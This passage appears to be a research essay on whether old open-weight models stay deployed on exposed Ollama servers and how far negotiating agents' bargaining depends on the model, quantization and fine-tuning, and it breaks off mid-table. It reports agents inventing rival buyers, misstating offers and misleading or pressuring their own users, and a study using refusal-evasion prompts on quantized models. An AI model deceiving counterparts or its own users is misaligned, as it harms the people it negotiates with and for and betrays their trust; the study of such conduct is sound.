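Ollama is a program for running models locally. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but an operator can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and some do so by accident. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, which indexes internet-connected machines, spent 293 days looking for open Ollama servers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

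Most of these hosts were short-lived. About 36 per cent appeared exactly once and contributed less than 1 per cent of the observations. Hosts seen more than 100 times made up 13 per cent of the total, or about 23,000 machines, but produced nearly 76 per cent of the observations. A purchasing agent in regular service would need a host as persistent as these.

The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order. SentinelLABS calls this ranking stable because it was the same whether counted by hosts, observations or days, so short-lived machines can't explain Llama's lead. Four-bit formats made up 72 per cent of the quantizations and 16-bit formats 19 per cent, so the typical copy is a derivative of the original model.

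A second team, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), scanned for Ollama servers every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. *Ollama in the Wild* reports 152,137 addresses over the year, with 10,473 online on the first day and 16,059 on the last. The median address appeared on five days, while 10.3 per cent appeared on at least 90. The Llama family made up 46 per cent of all model listings and Qwen2 21 per cent. Gemma 3 came third, just ahead of Qwen3, and Gemma 2 wasn't in the top ten, so only the first two places in the SentinelLABS ranking seem reliable.

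Xu and colleagues also counted individual models. Two old ones, listed as llama3:latest and mistral:latest, appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data. Dividing their yearly totals by 362 gives an average of about 1,420 servers a day for llama3:latest and 1,720 for mistral:latest. Llama 3.1 8B, listed as llama3.1:8b, averaged about 1,560. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, 22 months before the scan ended.

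A model that appears every day may be on different servers from one day to the next. Since addresses come and go so quickly, some of these sightings must be new installations of an old model, perhaps by people following an old tutorial. This is hardly more reassuring than old servers staying online, because operators can put new copies of an old model into service long after its developer has moved on to newer models.

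The best evidence of neglect concerns the Ollama program. For each of five security flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running a version from before the fix. By the end of the study, only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent had upgraded. Between 30 and 65 per cent had disappeared from the scan, so roughly a third or more were still running the flawed version. Operators who don't install security fixes probably don't replace working models either, but this is an inference, since the figures don't cover changes of model.

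### What counts as a Llama

A scanner that requests an Ollama server's model list receives each model's name, size, quantization and "primary model family", according to Ollama's *List models*. The family label seems to depend on a model's internal design, not on who made the model. Ollama's library page *mistral:7b* lists a Mistral AI model under "llama". A test page by attogram (2025) shows the same label on Dolphin-Mistral, a derivative of a Mistral model, and shows two sizes of DeepSeek's R1 under "qwen2" and "qwen3", which are Alibaba's families.

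Counts by Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this inflates Llama's lead. The most common individual model was smollm2:135m, a tiny model from Hugging Face, with 1.49 million listings. Only the llama and qwen2 families have that many, so it must be counted in one of them, most likely llama. Together with mistral:latest, it would then make up about 24 per cent of the llama total. Another 24 per cent comes from four models in the top ten whose names identify them as Meta's. The other half is spread over less common models, which could come from any developer.

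The label "llama" could also cover Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and a wholesaler's fine-tuned version, which could bargain quite differently. Even a model's name doesn't conclusively identify it, because Ollama has updated the model it offers as Mistral 7B and a server may still hold the earlier file. But the server's reply includes a cryptographic fingerprint of each model's contents, so counting fingerprints could show how many servers hold identical copies.

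### Installed models and working agents

A model on this list is on the server's disk, but the operator may never use it. SentinelLABS found that the average host listed three models in March and four by the last months of the year. The most common combination of model families was Llama with Qwen2, on 40,694 hosts. If the operator of one of these hosts moved all its work from Llama to Qwen2 but kept the Llama file, the list would not change.

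SentinelLABS also recorded whether hosts were running a model at the time of the scan. Small rented servers usually were. Machines on home and telecom networks listed more models but were less often running one, which suggests that their owners collect models and use them occasionally. A group of 5,000 highly capable hosts was online 87 per cent of the time, with an average of 1.8 models running. These hosts are the best evidence of sustained use in either scan, but SentinelLABS doesn't break the figure down by model, so the running models could be old or new.

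Just over 48 per cent of hosts advertised tool use, meaning that a model on the host can ask the surrounding software to do something, such as look up a price or send an email. Ollama's library lists tool use as a feature of the models themselves, including Mistral 7B, so SentinelLABS goes too far when it describes the persistent hosts as "configured for action". These models could operate a purchasing system, but the scan can't show how many operators had connected one.

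Both scans also miss every server behind a firewall, where a competent firm would put a purchasing agent. Operators who leave a server open to strangers are probably less careful than average, so the scans may overstate how common old software is. It's harder to guess whether the hidden servers run older or newer models, because a careful firm might replace its models promptly or might test one thoroughly and then keep it unchanged for years. Some of the visible hosts may be decoys that security companies set up to study attackers.

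### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's records measure use directly, in tokens read and written. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's models had 37.4 per cent of the service's open-model tokens in January 2025 and none by August. Two DeepSeek models had up to 75.6 per cent in June 2025, but by January 2026 DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1 per cent, and a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi had released the month before had 27.2 per cent.

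Meta's figure is zero because OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's top ten models, and none of those were Meta's. An unlisted model can't have had more tokens than the tenth model, which can't have had more than a tenth of the listed total, so several Llama models could still have had a few per cent each. Some use of Llama may have continued. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, names a coding model based on Llama 2 among the Western open models whose use had surged by the last quarter of 2025. It also ranks Meta third among developers of open models for the year to November 2025, with 3.96 trillion tokens, although most of those could date from before August.

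The same study measures how long users stay with a model by grouping them by the month they started using it and tracking what share are active in each later month. Most groups shrank quickly. Among the groups it highlights, retention was highest for people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40 per cent of whom were still active in the fifth month. Retention was poor in every group that started with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

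Aubakirova and colleagues explain the loyal groups by a "glass slipper" effect. When a model is the first to solve a customer's problem, the customer builds software and habits around it and has little reason to switch when better models arrive. If this is right, a firm whose first workable purchasing agent ran on a particular model might keep that model for a long time. But the retention curves are weak evidence for the effect. The authors infer the fit between model and task from the retention itself, without seeing what users were doing, and the two groups with the best retention used closed models, which their developers can withdraw. Even in those groups, about 60 per cent of users were inactive by the fifth month.

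Little of this traffic is likely to be bargaining. Roleplay accounts for about 52 per cent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter and programming for another 15 to 20 per cent, and the study has no category for negotiation. Meta's fall therefore mostly reflects how quickly roleplay users and programmers changed models.

### Why hosted use changes faster

How long Mistral 7B stayed available depended on where it was hosted. Mistral AI released version 0.3 in May 2024 and retired it from its own hosted service on 30 March 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2024). Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, a retired model is "no longer accessible" there. The cloud company IONOS also hosted the model until August 2025, when it ended support and advised customers to switch to another model, according to IONOS Cloud's *Deprecation of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on AI Model Hub* (2025). Customers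 who relied on the hosted model had to move even if they were happy with it.

People who ran the model themselves had no such deadline. Xu and colleagues found that copies called mistral:latest stayed on exposed servers into 2026. GitLab, which sells software for programming teams, has stopped supporting Mistral 7B for customers who run their own models. But according to GitLab's *[Release Note] Deprecation of Early Mistral Models*, they may continue to use it without technical help, which a firm could do by leaving its setup unchanged.

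Switching models voluntarily is also much easier on a hosted service. An OpenRouter customer can often do it by editing the model's name in a program, and can switch back the same day. Someone who runs a private server has to download the new model, check that it fits in memory and test it with the existing software. Their hardware is already paid for, so keeping the old model running costs little more than electricity.

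The scans and OpenRouter disagree partly because they count different things. OpenRouter counts tokens, so heavy users dominate its figures. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens. If a negotiation took 5,000 tokens in all, a purchasing agent could complete a thousand deals with the tokens used in 250 such requests. The scans count installed copies, so an idle model and a busy one look the same. An old model can therefore lose nearly all of its share of tokens while its remaining users use it as much as before, and its installed count can stay the same after everyone has stopped using it.

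The two records also cover different models. OpenRouter's data show models with fewer than 15 billion parameters losing share, but Aubakirova and colleagues warn that these are the models people most often run themselves, and that their total use may well have grown. The server scans are consistent with this, as the most common model size on exposed servers was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26 per cent of hosts. Falling hosted traffic for Llama 3.1 8B is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped using it.

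### Which measure matters for bargaining

Private copies matter more than hosted ones to the argument from released weights, because only the operator can replace a private copy, and the scans show that many operators don't update their software.

Hosted traffic still suggests that people leave old models within months when switching is easy. It is reasonable to expect a firm that loses money through a bad negotiating agent to do the same, but only once it notices the loss. A programmer sees at once when a model writes code that doesn't run. An agent that always holds out for 60 per cent gets some very good deals and fails to close others, and its owner may blame the failures on the other side. The pressure to switch to better models could therefore be much weaker for firms that use negotiating agents than for programmers.

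Neither the server scans nor the hosted traffic data show how many deals each version of a model negotiates in a month, which is the number needed to settle the matter. The scans do show that well over a thousand exposed servers a day had Llama 3.1 8B ready to run. If one in a hundred of those servers (an invented figure) were negotiating for somebody, there would be about 16 such agents, plus an unknown number behind firewalls. But a single busy purchasing agent could negotiate with hundreds of suppliers, so the number of servers is a poor guide to how many firms would deal with such an agent.

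## Experiments on how far bargaining behaviour depends on the model

An old purchasing agent supports the argument from released weights only if the weights themselves make it bargain the way it does. Researchers can test this by giving several models the same role, instructions and deal, and comparing how they divide the money. They can also keep the model the same and change the wording, the stakes or the counterpart. If the division shifts widely with every change, a frozen copy has no stable bargaining habit to preserve. Researchers tried both approaches in 2026 and found large differences between models. Some models kept their habits under changes that greatly altered the results of others.

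### A supply-chain game

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between an AI seller and an AI buyer. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 units), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

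With high demand, the best order is 80 units. Demand varies around its average, so the buyer expects to sell about 76 of them, for $4,561. Production costs $2,400, which leaves a surplus of about $2,161. The payment determines how the two sides split this surplus, and a payment of $3,480 gives each side half.

The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they never agree. Each extra round multiplies a side's profit by its "patience" factor, which is 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. With a factor of 0.4, a profit of $1,000 agreed in the second round counts as $400. The agents receive these figures, the profit formulas, and instructions to maximise their own profit and refuse any loss. The instructions don't specify which offers to make.

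Each of nine models negotiated 240 times against a copy of itself. Liang and Xu then repeated the experiment without messages, so the agents could only exchange numbers and accept or reject them. The last column of the table gives the share of agreements that lost money for at least one side in the version with messages.

| Model | Buyer's share, with messages | Buyer's share, numbers only | Loss-making deals |
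|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-32B are open-weight models. Qwen3-Max appears to be hosted only, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed its size, and anyone could work that out if the weights were released. In a separate run, the open Qwen3-14B gave the buyer 63.1 per cent. Together, the three open Qwen models averaged about 61 per cent for the buyer, compared with 50 per cent for Google's models and 40 per cent for OpenAI's. Liang and Xu report a Qwen average of 70 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on Qwen3-Max.

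Each share has a margin of error of very roughly five percentage points, judging by how much individual deals varied, so OpenAI's three models are hard to tell apart in the version with messages. The 25-point gap between GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B is much too large to be due to chance, and both models had the same instructions.

The instructions also mattered a great deal. Buyers averaged 40 per cent of the surplus when their patience was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, and 71 per cent when those values were reversed. Liang and Xu attribute 90 per cent of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but all the factors in their calculation together explain only 15 per cent of the variation between deals. The calculation sorts models by capability and leaves out which company made them, so it misses most of the differences between models. Patience moved the average share by about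 31 percentage points, and the averages for the three companies spanned 30. An operator can change the patience setting by typing a different number, but must switch or retrain the model to change the company's effect.

### Tough buyers and soft sellers

When a model negotiates with a copy of itself, the buyer may get a large share either because the model is demanding as a buyer or because it is yielding as a seller. Liang and Xu also paired the three companies' flagship models with one another, 240 times in each combination of roles. The table below shows the buyer's share in these pairings and in the earlier ones.

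| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max is demanding as a buyer and yielding as a seller. As a buyer, it took more from every seller than the other two buyers did, and as a seller, it kept less with every buyer than the other two sellers did. This consistency across counterparts is good evidence of a disposition, but the disposition depends on the role, so it would be wrong to call the model "tough" or "soft" overall.

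Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest buyer in deals between companies, because it averaged 66.7 per cent. That average overstates its strength, since half of those deals were with Qwen3-Max, an easy seller to bargain with. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max faced that seller only in the earlier runs. When both buyers face the same seller, Qwen3-Max gets more than Gemini-3-Pro.

Deals also took longer when Qwen3-Max was buying from another company's model (more than four rounds) than when it was selling to one (fewer than two and a half). The shares in the table don't account for that delay, so holding out was less profitable than it looks.

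### What remained without messages

When agents could send only numbers, Liang and Xu found no detectable change in the buyer's share for five of the nine models, including all three Qwen models. The bargaining results of these five models therefore seem to come mainly from the offers they make and accept, rather than from persuasive language. This is less certain for Qwen3-32B, whose buyers lost 6.6 points, though that drop could be chance. Its negotiations also captured less of the possible surplus, 86 per cent instead of 96 per cent.

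According to the study's abstract, the order of the three companies persists without messages. This is true of their flagship models. But averaged over each company's three models, OpenAI's buyers rose from 40 to 52 per cent and Google's fell from 50 to 46, so the two companies swapped places behind Qwen, which kept its lead. Most of OpenAI's rise came from GPT-4o-mini, whose buyers gained 24 points.

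GPT-4o-mini was just as unsteady in other tests. When the resale price rose from $60 to $120, which tripled the profit margin, its buyers' share rose from 40 to 67 per cent. Their share was 20 per cent when both sides had a patience of 0.9, and 45 per cent when Liang and Xu removed patience from the instructions. The share for GPT-5.2's buyers stayed between 36 and 42 per cent through all these changes. A frozen copy of GPT-5.2 would therefore divide a surplus in a recognisable way, at least in this game, whereas a frozen copy of GPT-4o-mini would divide it quite differently depending on the set-up. Both are hosted models, so the comparison is only an illustration. The open model Qwen2.5-14B gave buyers 50 to 56 per cent with or without messages and with or without patience, so weak models aren't always unsteady.

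### Opening prices, languages and users

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that agreements depend largely on the first numbers in the conversation. They had copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, buy and sell a car while negotiating over ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. They ran 400 negotiations with randomly drawn priorities and varied whether each side knew what the other wanted. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with how much the buyer or seller cared about price.

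There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers didn't set the opening prices at random, so something else may have pushed opening and final prices in the same direction. The agents also saw their priorities mainly as labels, such as "critical" or "flexible", which made it hard for them to bargain according to the exact weights.

Even if opening prices had a very strong effect on Qwen3-235B, it would still have a bargaining disposition, because a disposition can be a regular way of responding to circumstances rather than a fixed demand like 60 per cent. Every unmodified copy would share the tendency to follow the first number. The result of any one deal would then depend on who named the first price, and a counterpart that knew of the tendency could exploit it for as long as the copy stayed in use.

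Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another open-weight model. In both models, sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything valuable in return. Telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seller's own score fell by 0.04 with Qwen and by 0.02 with DeepSeek, although the DeepSeek change could be noise. Qwen buyers tended to resist what they thought the seller wanted, while DeepSeek buyers accommodated it.

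Switching from one of these models to the other would therefore change how an agent buys but would leave its habit as a seller largely in place. That shared habit might not come from the weights, since both models were told "Making a deal is important!" and urged to accept any offer better than walking away.

The language of a negotiation can also change how models bargain. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games with four older hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They told the agents to bargain in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati, or gave no language instruction, in which case the agents used English. In one type of game, the first player proposes how to split 100 units, and both players get nothing if the second refuses. The second player accepted 93 per cent of proposals in English and 84 per cent in Gujarati. The first player's opening offer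 averaged 43 units in English and 38 in Punjabi.

In a game about the price of a single item, though, language had no statistically significant effect on how buyer and seller divided the gain. Differences between models also persisted across languages. As the seller, GPT-4o captured at least 19 of the 20 units of gain in English, while GPT-3.5 captured less than 1. In Gujarati, GPT-4o captured 13 to 17, while GPT-3.5 lost money on average. Sinha and colleagues tested no open-weight models, so the result doesn't show that such models would differ as consistently across languages.

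A user who talks to the agent during a negotiation can change how much it wins. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could also consult a user, in 11,200 runs of seven games. GPT-5.6 Terra, an AI model, played the user. Across eight models, having a user raised the payout by an average of 13.7 per cent. The payout for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developer is known for releasing weights, rose by 16.7 per cent. For that model, the effect ranged from a gain of 41.5 per cent in a game about the price of one item to a loss of 5.2 per cent in a game about dividing several kinds of item.

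Most of this seems to come from what the user said. When the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the payout fell by 0.3 per cent. With a real consultation at the start and stock replies afterwards, it rose by 7 per cent. The agents may therefore have benefited from GPT-5.6 Terra's advice, in which case the result would be little evidence about the agents' own weights.

Misconduct followed a different pattern. Agents were roughly twice as likely to mistreat the other side when a user was present, for example by inventing rival buyers or misstating earlier offers. In 14.3 per cent of games they also misled or pressured their own user. Pan and colleagues found that these problems persisted even when the user sent only stock replies. The user's advice therefore can't explain the misconduct, which looks more like a tendency in the models that appears only under certain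 conditions. A developer that tested an open-weight model without users before release could easily miss this tendency.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. When both sides used GPT-5.2, the buyer earned $607 a deal on average and the seller $926. When the seller used GPT-5-mini instead, its average profit fell to $680 and the buyer's rose to $824. Of the $247 the seller lost per deal, $217 went to the buyer and about $30 disappeared because the agents agreed on slightly worse quantities. The buyer's average share rose from 37.9 to 52.3 per cent, although its own model hadn't changed.

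A better buying agent is likewise worth more when the seller's agent is weaker. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 on the buyer's side adds $45 a deal when the seller uses GPT-5.2, but $169 when the seller uses GPT-5-mini.

The owner of a weak agent might not notice any of this. A supplier using GPT-5-mini would have closed every deal in this experiment and made $680 on each, and would have discovered the missing $247 only by trying the other model.

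The pattern also appears outside games. In Anthropic's Project Deal, as Liang and Xu describe it, Claude agents traded employees' real belongings with no humans involved in the negotiations, and agents running more capable models sold for more and bought for less. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, also found large gaps between models in simulated consumer markets, according to a summary by Cosentino and colleagues. Some agents overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals.

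When the models come from different companies, the more capable one doesn't reliably get more of the surplus. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 both took most of the surplus when buying from Qwen3-Max, even though it was a flagship model. Liang and Xu conclude that a better model reliably creates more value but may not keep more of it.

Surprisingly few negotiations failed. All 480 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini ended in agreement, as did all 1,440 between flagship models. GPT-4o-mini failed to agree with its own copy 9 per cent of the time, or 15 per cent at the higher resale price. In the car negotiations about preferences, Qwen3-235B failed to agree 12 to 22 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 5 to 11 per cent. None of these models behaved like the purchasing agent that always insists on 60 per cent and lets deals collapse. In the supply-chain game, all nine models divided the surplus more evenly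 than theory predicts. For example, when the buyer was much less patient than the seller, its predicted share was about 13 per cent, but it averaged 40 per cent.

This is mildly reassuring about today's models, but the games made agreement attractive. An agent that refused every offer in the supply-chain game earned nothing, whereas a real buyer can often go to another supplier.

### Disposition and competence

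An old model that concedes too much may be disposed to concede, or it may be bad at working out what a deal is worth. These faults need different remedies. Competence here means how well a model calculates profits, keeps track of offers and finds terms that suit both sides, and disposition means how it uses that ability.

Many of the worst deals in the supply-chain game were plainly due to incompetence. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two oldest models, made most of the loss-making deals. They were also the only two of the nine that did not reason through problems before answering. Among the newer Qwen3 models, the share of loss-making deals fell with size, from 5.4 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model to 1.7 per cent for the 32-billion one and none for Qwen3-Max.

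An operator could prevent loss-making deals without changing the weights, by adding a small program that calculates the profit before the agent accepts. Liang and Xu recommend this for weaker models. However, when Qwen3-Max negotiated with a copy of itself, the two captured 98.7 per cent of the possible surplus and never made a loss-making deal, yet the seller earned only $131 on average while the buyer earned $1,405. A profit check would let all of those deals through, so it would not correct Qwen3-Max's habits as a seller, which seem unlikely to come from bad arithmetic.

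When Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 reason more before each move, it reached agreement sooner, but the change in the buyer's share, from 41 to 37 per cent, was not statistically significant. If GPT-5.2 had been dividing the surplus that way because it hadn't thought hard enough, more reasoning should have made a clearer difference. However, they tested only one model this way.

When a model bargains against copies of itself, it can be much harder to tell demanding buyers from soft sellers. At the higher resale price, GPT-4o-mini buyers earned an estimated $2,782 per attempted deal, including failed and loss-making ones, compared with $2,059 for GPT-5.2 buyers. Liang and Xu attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's aggressive buying, but the sellers were also GPT-4o-mini, and sellers that gave too much away would have produced the same result. Liang and Xu also tested the open Qwen models only against their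 own copies, so the Qwen buyers' large share could come from demanding buyers, soft sellers or both.

The car negotiations fall somewhere in between. Agents that received a list of the other side's priorities usually described them correctly, yet they often conceded on those points without asking for something they valued in return. Cosentino and colleagues attribute this to a lack of skill in planning over several turns. They tried to correct it by having agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in exchange. For informed Qwen agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent and made the deals no more efficient, so a sensible instruction from the operator didn't fix the weakness. The weakness could equally be a habit of accommodating people, which developers may have encouraged by training models to be helpful.

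Incompetence is usually less worrying than a demanding disposition for the argument from released weights. The owner of an incompetent model bears most of the losses and can replace the model or add a profit check, whereas a demanding disposition can make its owner money, as the 60 per cent rule sometimes does. Most of the evidence about weaker models concerns incompetence and therefore supports the optimists. The clearest example of a demanding disposition is Qwen3-Max as a buyer, and Alibaba could presumably still revise that model.

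### What laboratory games leave out

Liang and Xu deliberately left out most of the controls that companies put around negotiating software, such as price limits, cost databases and human approval. This was reasonable, because those controls would have hidden the differences between models, but it means the results describe models with very little scaffolding. A firm that lets its agent offer only prices from an approved list could replace Qwen3-32B with GPT-5-mini and see little change.

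Giving every model the same instructions similarly hides how much operators differ. Liang and Xu cite two studies of this difference. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and identified the strategy in those instructions as a central influence on the results. Imas, Lee and Misra kept the model fixed and still found substantial variation depending on who had written its instructions.

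Most of the games are also single deals between strangers. The agents have no reputation to protect, and the only threat they can carry out is to refuse the deal. A habit that looks harmless in one deal might cause trouble when the same two firms negotiate every week, or the other firm might learn to work around it.

Bargaining results also depend on the counterpart. GPT-5.2's results varied with the seller, and the share that a frozen copy of an open model wins in 2028 will likewise depend partly on the models it meets then. The open models in these experiments may also differ from the ones in circulation. Private servers mostly run compressed copies, but neither Liang and Xu nor Cosentino and colleagues compared an original model's bargaining with that of its compressed or fine-tuned copies.

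## What compression, fine-tuning and distillation do to a model's behaviour

Most copies on private servers have been quantized to 4 bits, and a firm may also fine-tune a model before letting it negotiate. Either change can alter the bargaining habits in the released weights. Quantization usually keeps a copy's behaviour close to the original's, but the exceptions are hard to predict. Fine-tuning can change behaviour drastically. In one 2026 experiment, it cut the share of available deals that an AI seller closed from 97 per cent to 49 per cent.

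### Rounding errors and refusals

Quantization adds a small rounding error to each weight, so a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B contains billions of these errors. Nobody chooses them to affect a particular behaviour, so one would expect them to act like random noise, which might make a habit less consistent but wouldn't push it in one direction.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with their originals. On 400 requests designed to get past a model's refusals, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45 per cent and its 4-bit copy with 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it wasn't better at recognising harmful ones. In a different test, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful answers more often than its original. The third model, Qwen3-4B,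 showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then altered the original weights by the same overall amount in other ways. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random numbers, moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in behaviour, and scaling them up or down changed it almost in proportion. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. Another 4-bit format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, shifted neither model's results. Two files labelled as 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

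Even 8-bit copies, which are much closer to the originals, changed the outcome for 3 to 10 per cent of individual requests in one of Kaya's tests. The overall rates barely moved, since the changes went both ways. Likewise, a compressed purchasing agent may have the same disposition as the original and still reject an offer that the original accepted.

### More of the same mistakes

A negotiator has to make a series of decisions, whereas refusing a request takes one reply. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested compressed models on longer tasks, as agents serving simulated customers of a shop or a telephone company. They ran six open-weight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, four of them in both settings. The agents' final scores didn't change significantly at 4 bits in any of the ten combinations of model and setting.

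Compression caused damage that appeared in the logs but not in the scores. In the telephone tasks, Gemma-4-31B often tried to use software tools that weren't on its list. These calls rose from 19.5 per cent of its tool calls at 16 bits to 38.3 per cent at 4 bits. The 4-bit agent mostly repeated the original's mistakes, with only 0.18 per cent of its invalid calls naming a tool that the original had never wrongly tried. Error rates rose significantly in only one other combination, and from a much lower level. The telephone agents showed no such increase at 8 bits.

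Jang and colleagues suggest that quantization mostly changes decisions in which the model's two best options were nearly tied. If that also holds for bargaining, quantization would best preserve an agent's strong habits, including bad ones. An agent that firmly refuses anything below 60 per cent would go on refusing, while one that is about equally likely to accept or refuse 40 per cent could change its answer in many deals.

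The final scores stayed flat partly because the benchmark allowed ten failed tool calls in each conversation, so agents could recover from mistakes. When Jang and colleagues counted a conversation as a success only if it had no more than two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Gemma-4-31B grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. An agent that calls a nonexistent tool can try another, but mistakes in a negotiation are often harder to undo, because accepting a bad price may bind the agent's owner to a contract.

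### The missing bargaining test

None of these quantization studies compares how an original model and its 4-bit copy bargain. Results on other behaviour don't show whether compression changes bargaining, because the effect found depends on what researchers measure. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that compression left refusals and multiple-choice measures of social bias unchanged, but that such tests miss the bias a model expresses when it writes freely. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) found that the personality types researchers assign to models shift with compression, the prompt and the method of choosing words. It recommends treating these types as descriptions of behaviour under particular conditions rather than as fixed identities.

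*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides the closest test of strategic behaviour. A model and an opponent repeatedly choose between two actions, A and B, and a table gives the points for each combination. The model has to infer the opponent's strategy, such as choosing A 70 per cent of the time, from earlier rounds. Quantized and full-precision versions of three Qwen3 models differed little in how accurately they did this, but the comparison didn't cover how they then played. Elsewhere in the study, models often failed to act on what they had inferred, and using that information optimally would have raised their payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. A quantized model could therefore infer an opponent's strategy as well as the full-precision version and still bargain differently.

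Some researchers already use compressed models in negotiation experiments. *Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), a replication from a master's course at the University of Amsterdam, ran some models at 8 bits and larger ones at 4 bits to save memory. This makes it hard to separate the effect of compression from differences between the models.

A proper experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could start with Qwen3-32B, which gave buyers 66.8 per cent of the surplus in Liang and Xu's supply-chain game. They would make 4-bit copies in several formats, and an 8-bit copy to show how much results vary under a change that should hardly matter. The original and every copy would then negotiate the same deals against the same counterpart, as both buyer and seller. Researchers would mainly compare the average share of the surplus, the rate of failed negotiations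 and the rate of loss-making deals.

Liang and Xu's averages had a margin of error of roughly five points with 240 negotiations. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of negotiations, so about 1,500 for each copy in each role would reduce it to two points. Copies with shuffled rounding errors, like Kaya's, would show whether any change came from the quantization format or simply from disturbing the weights.

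### Training a model to bargain

Fine-tuning changes the weights deliberately. For each training example, a program calculates how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A weight *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the slope of the error with respect to that weight and *η* is the step size. Fine-tuning with an adapter changes only the adapter's extra weights in this way and leaves the original weights fixed.

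In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to negotiate the price of consumer goods. The buyer has a private maximum price *b* and the seller a private minimum *s*. If they agree on a price *p* between the two, the buyer's share of the surplus is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller gets the rest. With a maximum of $100, a minimum of $60 and a price of $70, the buyer gets 75 per cent. Sometimes the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum and the right result is no deal, but neither side knows whether this is the case.

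The seller names a price first, and the two sides bargain for up to ten rounds. They send messages, but only a formal offer or acceptance is binding, so the researchers can score every negotiation automatically. The agent's instructions include its price limit and advice on tactics, such as opening aggressively and making gradually smaller concessions.

Training had an imitation stage and a reinforcement stage. In the imitation stage, Bergemann and colleagues had another open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiate against itself. They then filtered the transcripts and trained the Qwen models to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's next move at each turn.

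In the reinforcement stage, the Qwen models negotiated against GPT-4.1. Each model made eight attempts at the same deal, and training made the attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its behaviour after imitation. The score for an attempt was

*R* = 0.5 × (valid format) + 0.5 × (commands that ran) + 0.5 × (consistent offers) + (share of surplus).

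Each term lies between 0 and 1. The last term is zero both when there is no deal and when the agent accepts a loss. A seller with a $60 minimum that sells for $50 therefore scores no worse on that term than one that sensibly walks away.

The table shows some of the results against GPT-4.1. The first three rows cover cases where a profitable deal was possible, and the last covers cases where it wasn't.

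| Measure | Original Qwen3 | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
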